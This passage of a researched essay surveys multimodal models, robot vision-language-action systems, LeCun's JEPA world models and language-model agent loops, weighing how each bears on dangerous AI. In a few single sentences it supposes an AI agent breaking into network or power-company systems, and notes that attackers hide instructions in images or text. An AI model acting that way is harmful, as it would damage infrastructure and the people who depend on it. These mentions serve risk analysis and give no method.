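It is also consistent with the bad maps of Manhattan. Reaching one destination is a goal with a single sub-goal, for which the bound places no constraint on the network's map, so a network can give excellent directions with hardly any map. For the argument about danger, this means that a language model's world model has to be judged one subject at a time. People constantly record what they typed into a computer and what it did in response, so a model can learn from text how computers behave. They seldom write down what happens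 when a wet glass slips, so a text-trained model is more likely to have gaps there, which may stay hidden until an unusual situation arises.

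## From 2021: models that see, hear and move robots

Text leaves gaps in a model's knowledge of the physical world. An obvious way to fill them is to train the model on pictures, video, sound and robot movements too. Since about 2021, researchers have mostly done this by turning each kind of data into a sequence that an ordinary transformer can process.

### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced a way of feeding images to a transformer that later systems widely copied:

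1. Cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A picture 224 pixels wide and high gives 196 of these patches.
2. Write each patch as a list of 768 numbers, three colour values for every pixel.
3. Multiply the list by a learned matrix, which turns it into a list of the length that the transformer uses for a token.
4. Add a learned list of numbers that marks the patch's position.

After that, the transformer processes the patches as it would process words. It starts with almost no information about how the patches fit together in two dimensions, and has to learn this from the training images. Convolutional networks, the dominant image networks at the time, are built to treat nearby pixels as related and to recognise a cat wherever it appears in the image. When trained on mid-sized collections of images, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than these networks. With enough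 data, however, it did not need a component designed specially for vision. Trained on about 300 million images, it reached 88.55% on the photo-labelling test ImageNet, against 87.54% for a strong convolutional network trained on the same images, and used about a quarter of the computing time.

Sound can enter a transformer in much the same way, as short slices of a recording.

Engineers call a network that turns images into informative lists of numbers a vision encoder. To connect one to a finished language model, they have to translate its output into the form the language model uses for words. LLaVA, the system in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), does this with a single learned matrix W:

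$$H=WZ$$

Z is the encoder's output for an image, and H is a set of lists of numbers, each as long as the list that represents a word token. The language model then processes H together with the user's question.

DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) used a more elaborate connection to join an encoder that had learned to match images with captions to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. DeepMind froze both, so further training changed neither. One new module condensed each image or video into 64 lists of numbers, and new attention layers, inserted between the language model's own layers, gave the language model access to those lists. The system multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Because tanh(0) is zero, the system initially behaved exactly like Chinchilla, and visual information entered only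 as training moved α away from zero.

Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on six of 16 image and video tests when given 32 worked examples in its prompt. Its language model, Chinchilla, had never been trained on images, so what it had learned from text was already organised well enough to be linked to images.

In this approach, called late fusion, the system learns language and vision separately, and engineers then combine them. It saves money by reusing an expensive model, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still described it as the dominant method. In early fusion, or native multimodal training, one network learns from text and images together from the start, often without a separate encoder. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that early fusion did better at the same total size, but that the gap narrowed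 considerably as the text part of the late-fusion model grew. When the researchers started from trained parts instead of random weights, early fusion needed longer training to catch up. Early fusion therefore looks somewhat more efficient, but these results give little reason to think late fusion is a dead end.

### Does sight improve reasoning?

If language models reason badly because they lack vision, adding it should improve their reasoning in general. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision, and for its text-only predecessor.

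| Exam | GPT-4 with vision | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 | 213 |
| LSAT, for law schools | 163 | 161 | 149 |
| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 | 147 |
| GRE Verbal (out of 170) | 169 | 165 | 154 |
| AMC 12, school mathematics (out of 150) | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| AMC 10, school mathematics (out of 150) | 30 | 36 | 36 |

Across 34 exams, GPT-4 scored higher with vision on seven, lower on two and the same on 25. Its GRE Verbal score rose four points with vision even though that exam tests reading and vocabulary, which suggests that some of the other differences are noise too. GPT-4 without vision usually improved on GPT-3.5 by much more than vision added.

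*Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) covers an exam in which 43% of the mathematics questions required understanding an image. On the 2023 exam, GPT-4 scored 54.55% in mathematics without the images, 65.91% with them, and 75% when the researchers replaced the images with written captions. These percentages fit 24, 29 and 33 right answers out of 44, so each gain amounts to only four or five questions. Still, GPT-4 had lacked the information in the images, and it used that information at least as well when it was given in words.

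These exams measure how much seeing a diagram helps, not whether training on images makes a network better at reasoning about text. That depends partly on how developers add the images. Late fusion can weaken a model's language ability if the developers also retrain the language model. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) added images and robot data to Google's language model PaLM. The smallest version lost 87.3% of its performance at generating language, while the largest lost 3.9%. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found a similar loss in models for Basque. Including some text-only examples in the training data reduced the loss, but it remained considerable.

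Training on text and images together from the start does less harm to language ability. Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained networks on 250 billion tokens of text plus varying amounts of image data. The added images hardly changed average scores on 16 text benchmarks. To predict text as well as a text-only network, the multimodal networks needed 4.7% to 16.9% more total computation, depending on the share of images. They were also better at spatial puzzles posed entirely in words.

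That improvement could have come from the captions, since image data brings its own text. In a follow-up, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of networks on identical text in identical order. One network of each pair received the images, and the other received a meaningless blank in place of every patch. If L is the average penalty for predicting text, the benefit of the images is

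$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\text{blank}}-L_{\text{image}}}{L_{\text{image}}}$$

For text that accompanied images, Δ grew from about 3.4% to 8.1% as the researchers used more computing power. For ordinary text it stayed near zero, between −0.095% and 0.128%, and average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same. Images did improve the largest network's performance on some purely verbal tasks, most reliably on locating things, navigating and planning a series of moves. Gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent, which weakens the case that sight supplies physical common sense in particular.

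When joint training does harm performance on text, the harm may come more from the text that accompanies the images than from the images themselves. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding video without captions slightly improved predictions on one collection of text, whereas adding captioned images gave the worst text predictions of any mixture tested. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), small text-only networks overtook multimodal ones as training went on. But a network trained on the multimodal network's text without the images also scored 5.7 points below the original text-only network. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from changes in the text and how the network received it.

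On this evidence, a text-only model is somewhat worse at spatial tasks but only slightly worse at general reasoning. The models in the controlled studies were far smaller than commercial ones (the largest in *More Than Seeing* used three billion weights per token), so vision could matter more in frontier models.

### Movements as tokens

A transformer can produce the numbers that control a robot arm as well as text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described DeepMind's Gato, a single network of 1.2 billion weights that captioned photographs, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The software scaled each continuous value, such as the force at a joint, to between −1 and 1 and put it into one of 1,024 equal bins. It gave these bins the next 1,024 token numbers after the 32,000 used for text, so Gato could predict motor commands in the same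 way as text.

Gato learned by imitating recordings of specialist agents. On more than 450 of 604 simulated tasks, it performed more than halfway between random behaviour and the specialist's level. In Atari games, the specialists it had copied outperformed it.

PaLM-E controls a robot less directly, by writing sentences. To clean up a spilled drink, for example, the robot might have to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over. PaLM-E writes one step at a time, and a separate controller turns that step into movement. PaLM-E then receives a new camera image and can change the plan. Driess and colleagues gave it only 320 examples of each of two simulated tasks that involved grasping and stacking objects. It succeeded about 32% of the time when trained on that robot's data alone, and about 74% when the training data also included data from other robots and general image-and-text data.

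In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) did without the separate controller. They took models that could already answer questions about images and trained them to output movements, calling the result a vision-language-action model. Each movement is a string of eight whole numbers. The first says whether the task is finished, the next three say how far to move the gripper in each direction, three more say how far to rotate it, and the last says how wide to open it. Every number except the first is one of 256 bins. In the version built on PaLM-E, the researchers reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to represent these bins. One training example paired the remark "I'm hungry" with a written plan to pick up a chocolate bar, followed by the numbers 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. During robot tasks, the software restricted the model to tokens that stood for valid movements.

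RT-2 and RT-1 both succeeded at familiar tasks just over 90% of the time. RT-1 was a much smaller network trained on the same robot recordings, but without RT-2's general training on images and text. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 averaged 62% and RT-1 32%. In the hardest new surroundings, an office desk with monitors on it, RT-2 succeeded only about a third of the time.

The advantage came from training on images and text from the internet. A five-billion-weight version trained from scratch on robot data succeeded in 9% of unfamiliar situations. The same network succeeded in 44% when the researchers started from weights trained on web data and kept some web data in the training mixture.

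RT-2 had not learned any new movements from the web, however. It could put a can beside a picture of Taylor Swift because it had been trained to move cans and had learned from the web to recognize her. It could not fold a towel, wipe a table or reliably grasp an object by the handle. When a related model trained to push blocks was given a pen to push, the pen rolled off the table.

### Why robots lag behind

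RT-2's success rates date from 2023 and are a poor guide to the best robots of late 2026. But researchers still say physical contact and real-time adaptation are among the hard parts. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug because the task involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, which is "much more complex than just predicting the next word". Robots face the same difficulty. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a survey of the field, conclude that multimodal language models are good at breaking a task into steps but often make predictions that violate physics, and adapt poorly to feedback in real time. They recommend combining these models with world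 models, such as those trained on video (Meta's V-JEPA 2 is one).

The shortage of data is a large part of the problem. Language models learn from text that people had already written, but to record robot movements, somebody has to buy a robot and operate it in real time. RT-2's robot data took 13 robots 17 months to collect, all in an office kitchen. Gato's training set included about 15,700 attempts by a real arm to stack blocks, each lasting 20 seconds, for a total of 87 hours. That was less than a thousandth of its control data, and nearly all the rest came from simulators and games. Simulated data is easier to collect, but it is hard to predict how objects slide and roll when pushed. Brohan and colleagues suggested that robots might also learn new skills from videos of people.

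### Joined senses and physical understanding

Some critics think more data of this kind would not be enough. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that combining modalities will not produce human-level AGI in the near term. His definition of AGI includes the ability to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. He argues that the Othello experiments show little about whether a language model understands the physical world, because a person can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way.

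Spiegel suspects that language models have learned an enormous set of rules about which words go together. Somebody who had never seen a fridge could still reject "the fridge is in the apple" by learning a special grammatical rule for those two words. With enough text, a network could learn such a rule for every case and sound as if it knew how big fridges are.

Spiegel argues that adding images does not fix this, because engineers usually train a separate module for each modality and then map the modules' outputs into a shared space of numbers. The shared numbers leave out some of what matters about a concept, and each output module fills in the rest in its own way, so the system's concepts may be inconsistent. Spiegel would prefer one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

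Much of this is an objection to late fusion, and several multimodal systems already come close to what Spiegel recommends. Gato produced words, button presses and joint movements from one set of weights. RT-2 used the same output vocabulary for answers and movements. The networks in *More Than Seeing* had no separate vision encoder, and training on images made them better at navigation problems posed only in words. That would be surprising if what they learned from images stayed separate from the rest of what they learned. RT-2's jump from 9% to 44% is even harder to explain if joined modalities share nothing useful for acting in the world.

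The suspicion about word rules is correct for some networks but not others. Of three transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, two had hardly any map of the city. The third gave directions that implied impossible streets, but Beckmann and colleagues later found a largely accurate map in its internal numbers.

Spiegel's point about data has held up better. Joint training transfers knowledge from one modality to another, but RT-2 did not learn movements that were missing from its robot recordings, and images did not reliably improve physical common sense. To repair a car, a robot would probably need much more experience handling objects, or a better way to learn from the experience it has. An AI without that skill would not meet Spiegel's definition of AGI, but it could still be very good at attacking computer networks.

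Adding vision to a language model does not make it a new architecture. OpenAI described GPT-4, which accepted images in 2023, as a transformer trained to predict the next token. LLaVA connected vision to language with one matrix, and RT-2 turned a question-answering model into a robot controller without adding any weights. The leading commercial models have taken both images and text for years, and attackers can now hide instructions in either. If dangerous AI must be able to see, products already on sale meet that requirement. Attaching a camera to a language model does not answer Yann LeCun's more fundamental objection to predicting the next word or pixel as a way of learning about the world.

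## From 2022: Yann LeCun's modular design and the world-model programme

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (June 2022), LeCun asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do, and how they could learn to reason and plan. He objects to making networks predict every detail. A network that generates video has to fill in every leaf on the roadside trees, whereas a driver only needs to know what the other cars will do. Nobody can predict the leaves, so much of the training effort is wasted.

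Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had previewed the answer that February. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but the best self-driving systems of the time needed millions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials. LeCun attributes the difference to the world model the teenager already has, which lets a driver who has never driven on snow predict that the car may skid.

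### Six modules

The design has six parts. VentureBeat illustrates it with an agent that has to drive in a nail and has no hammer.

- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task. For the nail, it sets perception to look for heavy, solid objects.
- The perception module turns sensor signals into an estimate of the present state of the world, keeping only what matters for the task.
- The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what will happen next, including after a proposed action. Since the future is uncertain, it must be able to give several predictions for one situation.
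- The cost module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls discomfort. The designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. It can penalise damage to the robot, wasted energy or the breaking of a hard-coded rule. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
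- The short-term memory stores present and predicted states, with their costs.

MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of 2019, already had rough counterparts of perception, the world model, the critic and the actor. But it learned its world model from the rewards and results of games it had played, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn mostly by watching, as babies seem to, and only occasionally by acting. The fixed intrinsic cost is also central to why LeCun expects such a machine to be safe, an expectation other researchers dispute.

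### One planning cycle

LeCun requires every module to be differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. A planner can then improve a list of actions by gradient descent, much as training improves a network's weights. With a single level of planning, the actor looks for

$$a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}=\arg\min\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=W(s_t,a_t)$$

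where s is a state, a is an action, W is the world model and C is the cost. The full design has several levels. For a robot making crêpes, a cycle with two levels would go like this:

1. Perception produces a detailed state, such as the positions of the hands and the ladle, and a coarser one, such as the stage the cooking has reached.
2. The upper-level actor proposes abstract actions: fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, fry the batter. The upper-level world model predicts the results, and the actor revises the list to lower the total cost.
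3. The system repeats this with different guesses about things it cannot know, which gives several scenarios.
4. Each abstract action becomes a condition for the lower level to meet, for example that the ingredients are properly mixed.
5. The lower level searches in the same way for arm movements that meet the condition.
6. The robot makes only the first movement, looks again and starts over.

According to VentureBeat, LeCun also wanted a faster mode of operation, borrowing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a network with something like both modes, which can either act directly from what it has learned or use planning to improve the first action it proposes.

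In 2022, Meta AI acknowledged that nobody had worked out exactly how to train the critic or the configurator, or how to use the short-term memory. It said that training world models might be the main challenge for AI over the coming decades.

### Predicting in a compressed space

For the world model, LeCun proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns one video clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for the clip that follows. A predictor network then predicts the second embedding from the first. Because the model doesn't have to predict the second clip's pixels, the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves.

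A robot's world model must also take account of the robot's actions. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training makes small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left\|P\big(E(o_k),g(a_k)\big)-E(o_{k+1})\right\|^2+\lambda R(E)$$

Here o is the robot's observation at step k, E is the encoder, g converts the action into suitable numbers, and P is the predictor. The first term is the average squared difference between the predicted embedding and the real one.

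On its own, that term has a useless solution, in which the encoder turns every image into the same numbers and the predictor is always right. Researchers call this collapse. It can't happen to a network that predicts pixels, because the network can't change the pixels it has to predict. The second term, R, penalises collapse, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One way to prevent collapse is VICReg, the method Meta AI described in 2022, which makes each number in the embedding vary by at least a set amount across examples and discourages the numbers from repeating each other's information. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses a newer method called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel has only about 15 million weights and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models.

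A JEPA can also represent uncertainty. For example, the car ahead may turn left or right at a junction, and an extra input to the predictor, called a latent variable, can select between these futures. Training has to limit how much information this variable carries, because otherwise it could contain the answer that the predictor should be learning to predict.

Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee a useful model. A planner scores a plan by the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and Zhong, 2026) points out that an embedding can contain an object's exact position while that position barely affects the distance. The planner may then rate a failed plan as nearly successful. Hu and colleagues improved planning by training the distances to match real differences in the state of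 the task, but this required the true state during training. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) also warns that predicting embeddings does not by itself make a network ignore texture or recover physical quantities. The loss favours predictable features, which may not be the ones a task depends on.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

The best-known test of the idea is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project with LeCun among its authors. The researchers began with more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They hid parts of each clip and trained an encoder of up to a billion weights, together with a predictor, to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they took the target embeddings from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights were a slow-moving average of the first copy's, so training could not directly adjust the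 second copy to make its outputs easier to predict.

They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The video included failed attempts and had no labels or rewards. Each action was seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opened.

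Assran and colleagues tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They gave it a photograph of the goal. The software sampled possible actions, predicted the embedding each would lead to, and kept those closest to the goal's embedding. It then sampled again around these, repeated this several times, and sent the result to the arm. After each action it took a new picture and planned again. The comparison system, Octo, learned by imitation, first from more than a million recorded robot attempts and then from the full collection that the 62 hours came from.

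| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure covers only 20 trials, so small differences probably mean little. For example, picking up and placing a cup succeeded more often than grasping one, even though it includes a grasp.

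In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator that they had adapted to the robot. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos, using 80 candidates per round, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, using 800. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. These results support LeCun's view that generating a picture of the future is a wasteful way to plan, but the two systems also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

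In the timed comparison, the software planned only one action ahead. For pick-and-place tasks, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination, and the software moved on to the next photograph after a fixed number of steps. People therefore did the planning that LeCun's design gives to its upper level. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The system had no configurator or trained critic, and its cost function was the distance to the goal image.

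V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, so the model is not an alternative to that architecture. It differs from a language model in its data and training objective, and the two can be combined. Assran and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model and got the best results of any system with about eight billion weights on several tests of answering questions about videos.

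### More computing power and a single goal image

In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues reported a much larger version, again from Meta, in *RoboJEPA*. They kept a V-JEPA encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to eight billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 23 collections, covering 12 kinds of robot. The error in predicting embeddings fell smoothly as they used more computing power, and a curve fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the error of the two largest.

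In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a consistent order as training increased. Models needed about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training to move the gripper to a position, and about three times as many to do so while holding an object. They began to get round an obstacle at about 10²¹ operations, and none could push an object towards a target until about 10²².

On the obstacle task, smaller models often beat larger ones when the researchers at first trained the models to imagine only two steps ahead from their own predictions. When they extended this to ten steps in the final phase of training and used sharper images, larger models did better. Training a network to predict from its own slightly wrong predictions seems to make it less likely to drift.

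Zholus and colleagues tested RoboJEPA on a real robot arm, giving it one image of the finished task and no images of the intermediate steps. They also tested two vision-language-action models, the same type of system as RT-2.

| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
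| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The researchers warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the systems differed in training as well as in how they received the goal. They suspect that the language-based models failed at lifting because words such as "lift" rarely appear in that robot's training data. But on pick-and-place, which they consider the hardest of the three tasks, both language-based models beat RoboJEPA. RoboJEPA's 27% is also far below V-JEPA 2's 65% to 80% on similar tasks. The set-ups differed, but much of V-JEPA 2's higher success rate seems to have come from the intermediate photographs.

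More computing power alone may not help much. Zholus and colleagues estimate that the models have learned almost all they can from their training data, and say that further progress will probably need more varied robot data. Language-based robots are also short of such data.

### Worlds to look at

Other companies use the term "world model" for systems that generate scenes. In ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, says a world model learns the structure of space and time, including how light falls on a surface and how a garden looks from a new angle.

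Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a photorealistic scene that a person or an AI agent can move through. Transformer reports that an agent can stay in one of these worlds for only a few minutes and can do little more complicated than walk and jump. World Labs has criticised both Genie 3 and its own earlier video generator for producing "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a generated city may look perfect from above but fall apart when somebody tries to drive through it.

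World Labs' newer system is meant to fix this by working with three-dimensional shapes as well as pictures. *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. It generates up to a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses, and the company says each new view stays consistent with everything the system has already processed. It can also output the scene as a 3D model, which users can convert for use in games. A stored 3D model will not change when the user looks away. It records where a door is, but may not record how heavy the door is or which way it opens.

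Generated worlds could still contribute to dangerous AI, because developers can use them to train agents that would be expensive or unsafe to train in real places. The technology is young. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

### Does every mistake ruin the result?

LeCun's best-known technical argument against language models is that their errors build up. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) attributes to LeCun and others the view that these models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". The arithmetic is the pⁿ of Alaswad and colleagues, which at a 1% error rate falls from 37% for 100 steps to 0.004% for 1,000. Now suppose that each step fails with probability e, but that the system notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do lasting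 damage. The chance of getting through n steps becomes

$$P=\big(1-e(1-c)\big)^n$$

With e at 0.01, this gives:

| Steps | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 0.005% | 37% |

The system in the last column makes as many mistakes as the one in the first, roughly ten in every 1,000 steps, but still succeeds in nine out of ten runs of 1,000 steps. LeCun's argument wrongly assumes that a mistake is permanent. Repairing 99% of errors allows runs 100 times longer at the same reliability, but success still falls exponentially with length, as he argued.

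The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces the single error rate with two, a higher one for the few tokens that hold a long text together and a much lower one for the rest. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text are critical and have a 1% error rate, and the others have a 0.001% error rate, the chance of a correct result is about 81%, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. This helps less if the number of critical tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text.

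Errors are sometimes worse than the formula implies, because one leads to another. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* found that models were better at the last digit of an answer when given the correct earlier digits, possibly because a model that has written wrong digits continues as if its task were to give a wrong answer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a formula for accumulating errors matched the measured failures of DeepSeek and Gemini models in several long, repetitive tasks, including some where the prompt spelled out the method. The paper suggests that attention becomes imprecise when many tokens look alike. An agent can often avoid this problem by writing a short program to do the repetitive part.

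*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats the stronger claim that a model cannot roll back an early error. The model cannot remove tokens it has already produced, but it can correct an earlier sentence in a later one, and a programming agent can run a test, read the error message and rewrite the file.

If the simple version of the argument were right, long agent runs would be impossible. At a fatal error rate of 1% per token, a run of 100,000 tokens would succeed less than once in 10⁴³⁶ attempts. Transformer says current models can carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, though often unreliably. An agent that completes half its runs of 100,000 tokens makes about seven lasting errors per million tokens. An AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, therefore roughly measures how rare its lasting errors have become. Successful long runs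 disprove a fixed ceiling on run length, though errors may still accumulate.

Alaswad and colleagues, who favour explicit world models, say that the main advantage of these models is that they can use feedback to correct their errors, not that they avoid errors altogether. But a programming agent that reads error messages uses feedback too. V-JEPA 2 predicts each state from its previous prediction, so errors accumulate, which Assran and colleagues list as a limitation. Its robot compensates by observing the scene again after every action. The argument therefore favours systems that get prompt, reliable feedback, whatever their architecture. Such feedback is available for much of programming, but in many physical and social tasks a mistake becomes apparent only much later.

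### AMI Labs and a narrower claim

LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), is based in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. It had about a dozen employees at the time, according to heise's *World model instead of LLM*. FutureSearch gives a median forecast of May 2028 for the company's first public release, and a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

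AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) calls generative models "astonishingly successful" for language but says they work badly on data from cameras and other sensors, which is continuous, noisy and largely unpredictable. The company says it will instead build models that predict abstract representations. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun made a similar argument at a conference in July 2026. He said that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

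Code and mathematics are sequences of symbols, so language models could still be dangerous on this view. Even if LeCun is entirely right about robots, a language-model agent could break into a power company's computer systems.

LeCun's position is testable as a claim about the physical world, but nobody has yet run a clean test. Researchers would need to train a JEPA and a vision-language-action model on the same robot data, give them the same goals and compare them on long, unfamiliar jobs. LeCun's case would be much stronger if the JEPA performed better without photographs of intermediate steps and its lead grew with more computing power. It would be much weaker if models that generate words, pixels or movement tokens did equally well, or if language-model agents learned to run machinery for hours from noisy sensor readings.

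## From 2023: language models given tools, notes and a loop of action

Leo Gao's 2020 sketch of a planner built on GPT-3 mostly needed a better language model and some ordinary software. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about two weeks later a game developer, Toran Bruce Richards, published AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 work on a goal without a person approving every thought. AutoGPT gave the model web search, a folder of files and a list of commands, and fed the result of each command back to it. The program fascinated programmers but worked poorly, often repeating the same search or splitting a goal into smaller and smaller tasks without finishing any. The basic design has changed little since then, although the models inside it have improved a great deal.

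### One turn of the loop

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a fairly simple program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. The program repeats these steps:

1. It assembles the text that the model will read: the goal, a description of each available tool, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning about what to do next.
3. The model writes a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run.
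4. The program recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the output to the record.
5. If the model has learned something that will matter later, it calls another tool to save a note in a file.
6. The program returns to the first step, unless the model has written a final answer or used up its allowance of time or tokens.

The written reasoning in the second step improves performance. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues had Google's PaLM play a text game of household chores. It completed 71% of tasks with their best prompt, which mixed reasoning with actions, compared with 45% when it wrote only actions.

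Suppose a web shop has charged some customers twice for delivery, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the code for "delivery", opens the most likely file and finds nothing wrong. It runs the shop's existing tests, which all pass, so they evidently don't cover the fault. It then writes a test for an order that ships from two warehouses, which fails because the total is £48 instead of £44. The agent traces the extra £4 to a function that runs once per parcel, changes it and runs all the tests again. The new test passes, but an old one for refunds now fails, because refunds relied on the previous behaviour. The agent revises its change, gets every test to pass and saves a note that delivery is charged per order, not per parcel.

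The agent's first guess was wrong and its first repair broke something else, but it soon fixed both mistakes because the computer reported each one within seconds. MuZero would have used its world model to simulate the consequences before acting. A programming agent can often act and check the result instead, so it needs a less accurate world model when actions are quick to try and easy to undo, which deleting a customer database is not.

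### Memory outside the weights

The model's weights stay the same throughout this process, so an agent has to store what it discovers elsewhere. (Researchers are also trying a different technique, which changes the weights so that models learn lastingly from their work.) An agent can store its discoveries in three places.

The context window is the text the network can read in a single run. The program sends the whole record at every step, so if each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth run starts from about 200,000. When the window fills up, the program has to delete old steps or ask the model to summarise them. A summary might leave out the fact that refunds depend on the parcel function. The model can also overlook text that is still in the window. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. When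 that document was in the middle, the model could do worse than with no documents. Later models are much better at finding a single fact in a long text.

The program stores records in a database outside the context window. It converts each record into a list of numbers, does the same with the current question, and fetches the records whose numbers are closest. This fails when the useful record doesn't resemble the question. For example, an agent investigating a slow checkout page may never retrieve a record about an expired security certificate. The search can also return an outdated record, since old information about the checkout page looks as relevant as new.

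Finally, the agent can write its own files, such as to-do lists, notes and programs, for a later session that starts with an empty context window to read. How well this works depends on the model's judgement about what to write down and when to reread it. A wrong note can do more damage than a missing one. If the web-shop agent had wrongly noted that the refund test was unreliable, later sessions might have ignored a real fault.

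*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed how much an agent could gain from its own files. It used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, working from text descriptions of the player's surroundings and possessions instead of images. GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a short JavaScript program to carry it out, and revised the program using error messages and feedback from the game. A second call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager saved the program in a library. For each new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs from that library.

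Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, including a version of AutoGPT, and was the only one to make diamond tools. When the researchers removed the call that judged whether a task had succeeded, Voyager found 73% fewer items. So an agent with fixed weights could get better at a game over time by collecting programs that worked. However, the researchers had given GPT-4 commands that handled much of the movement, and its training data presumably included a lot about Minecraft.

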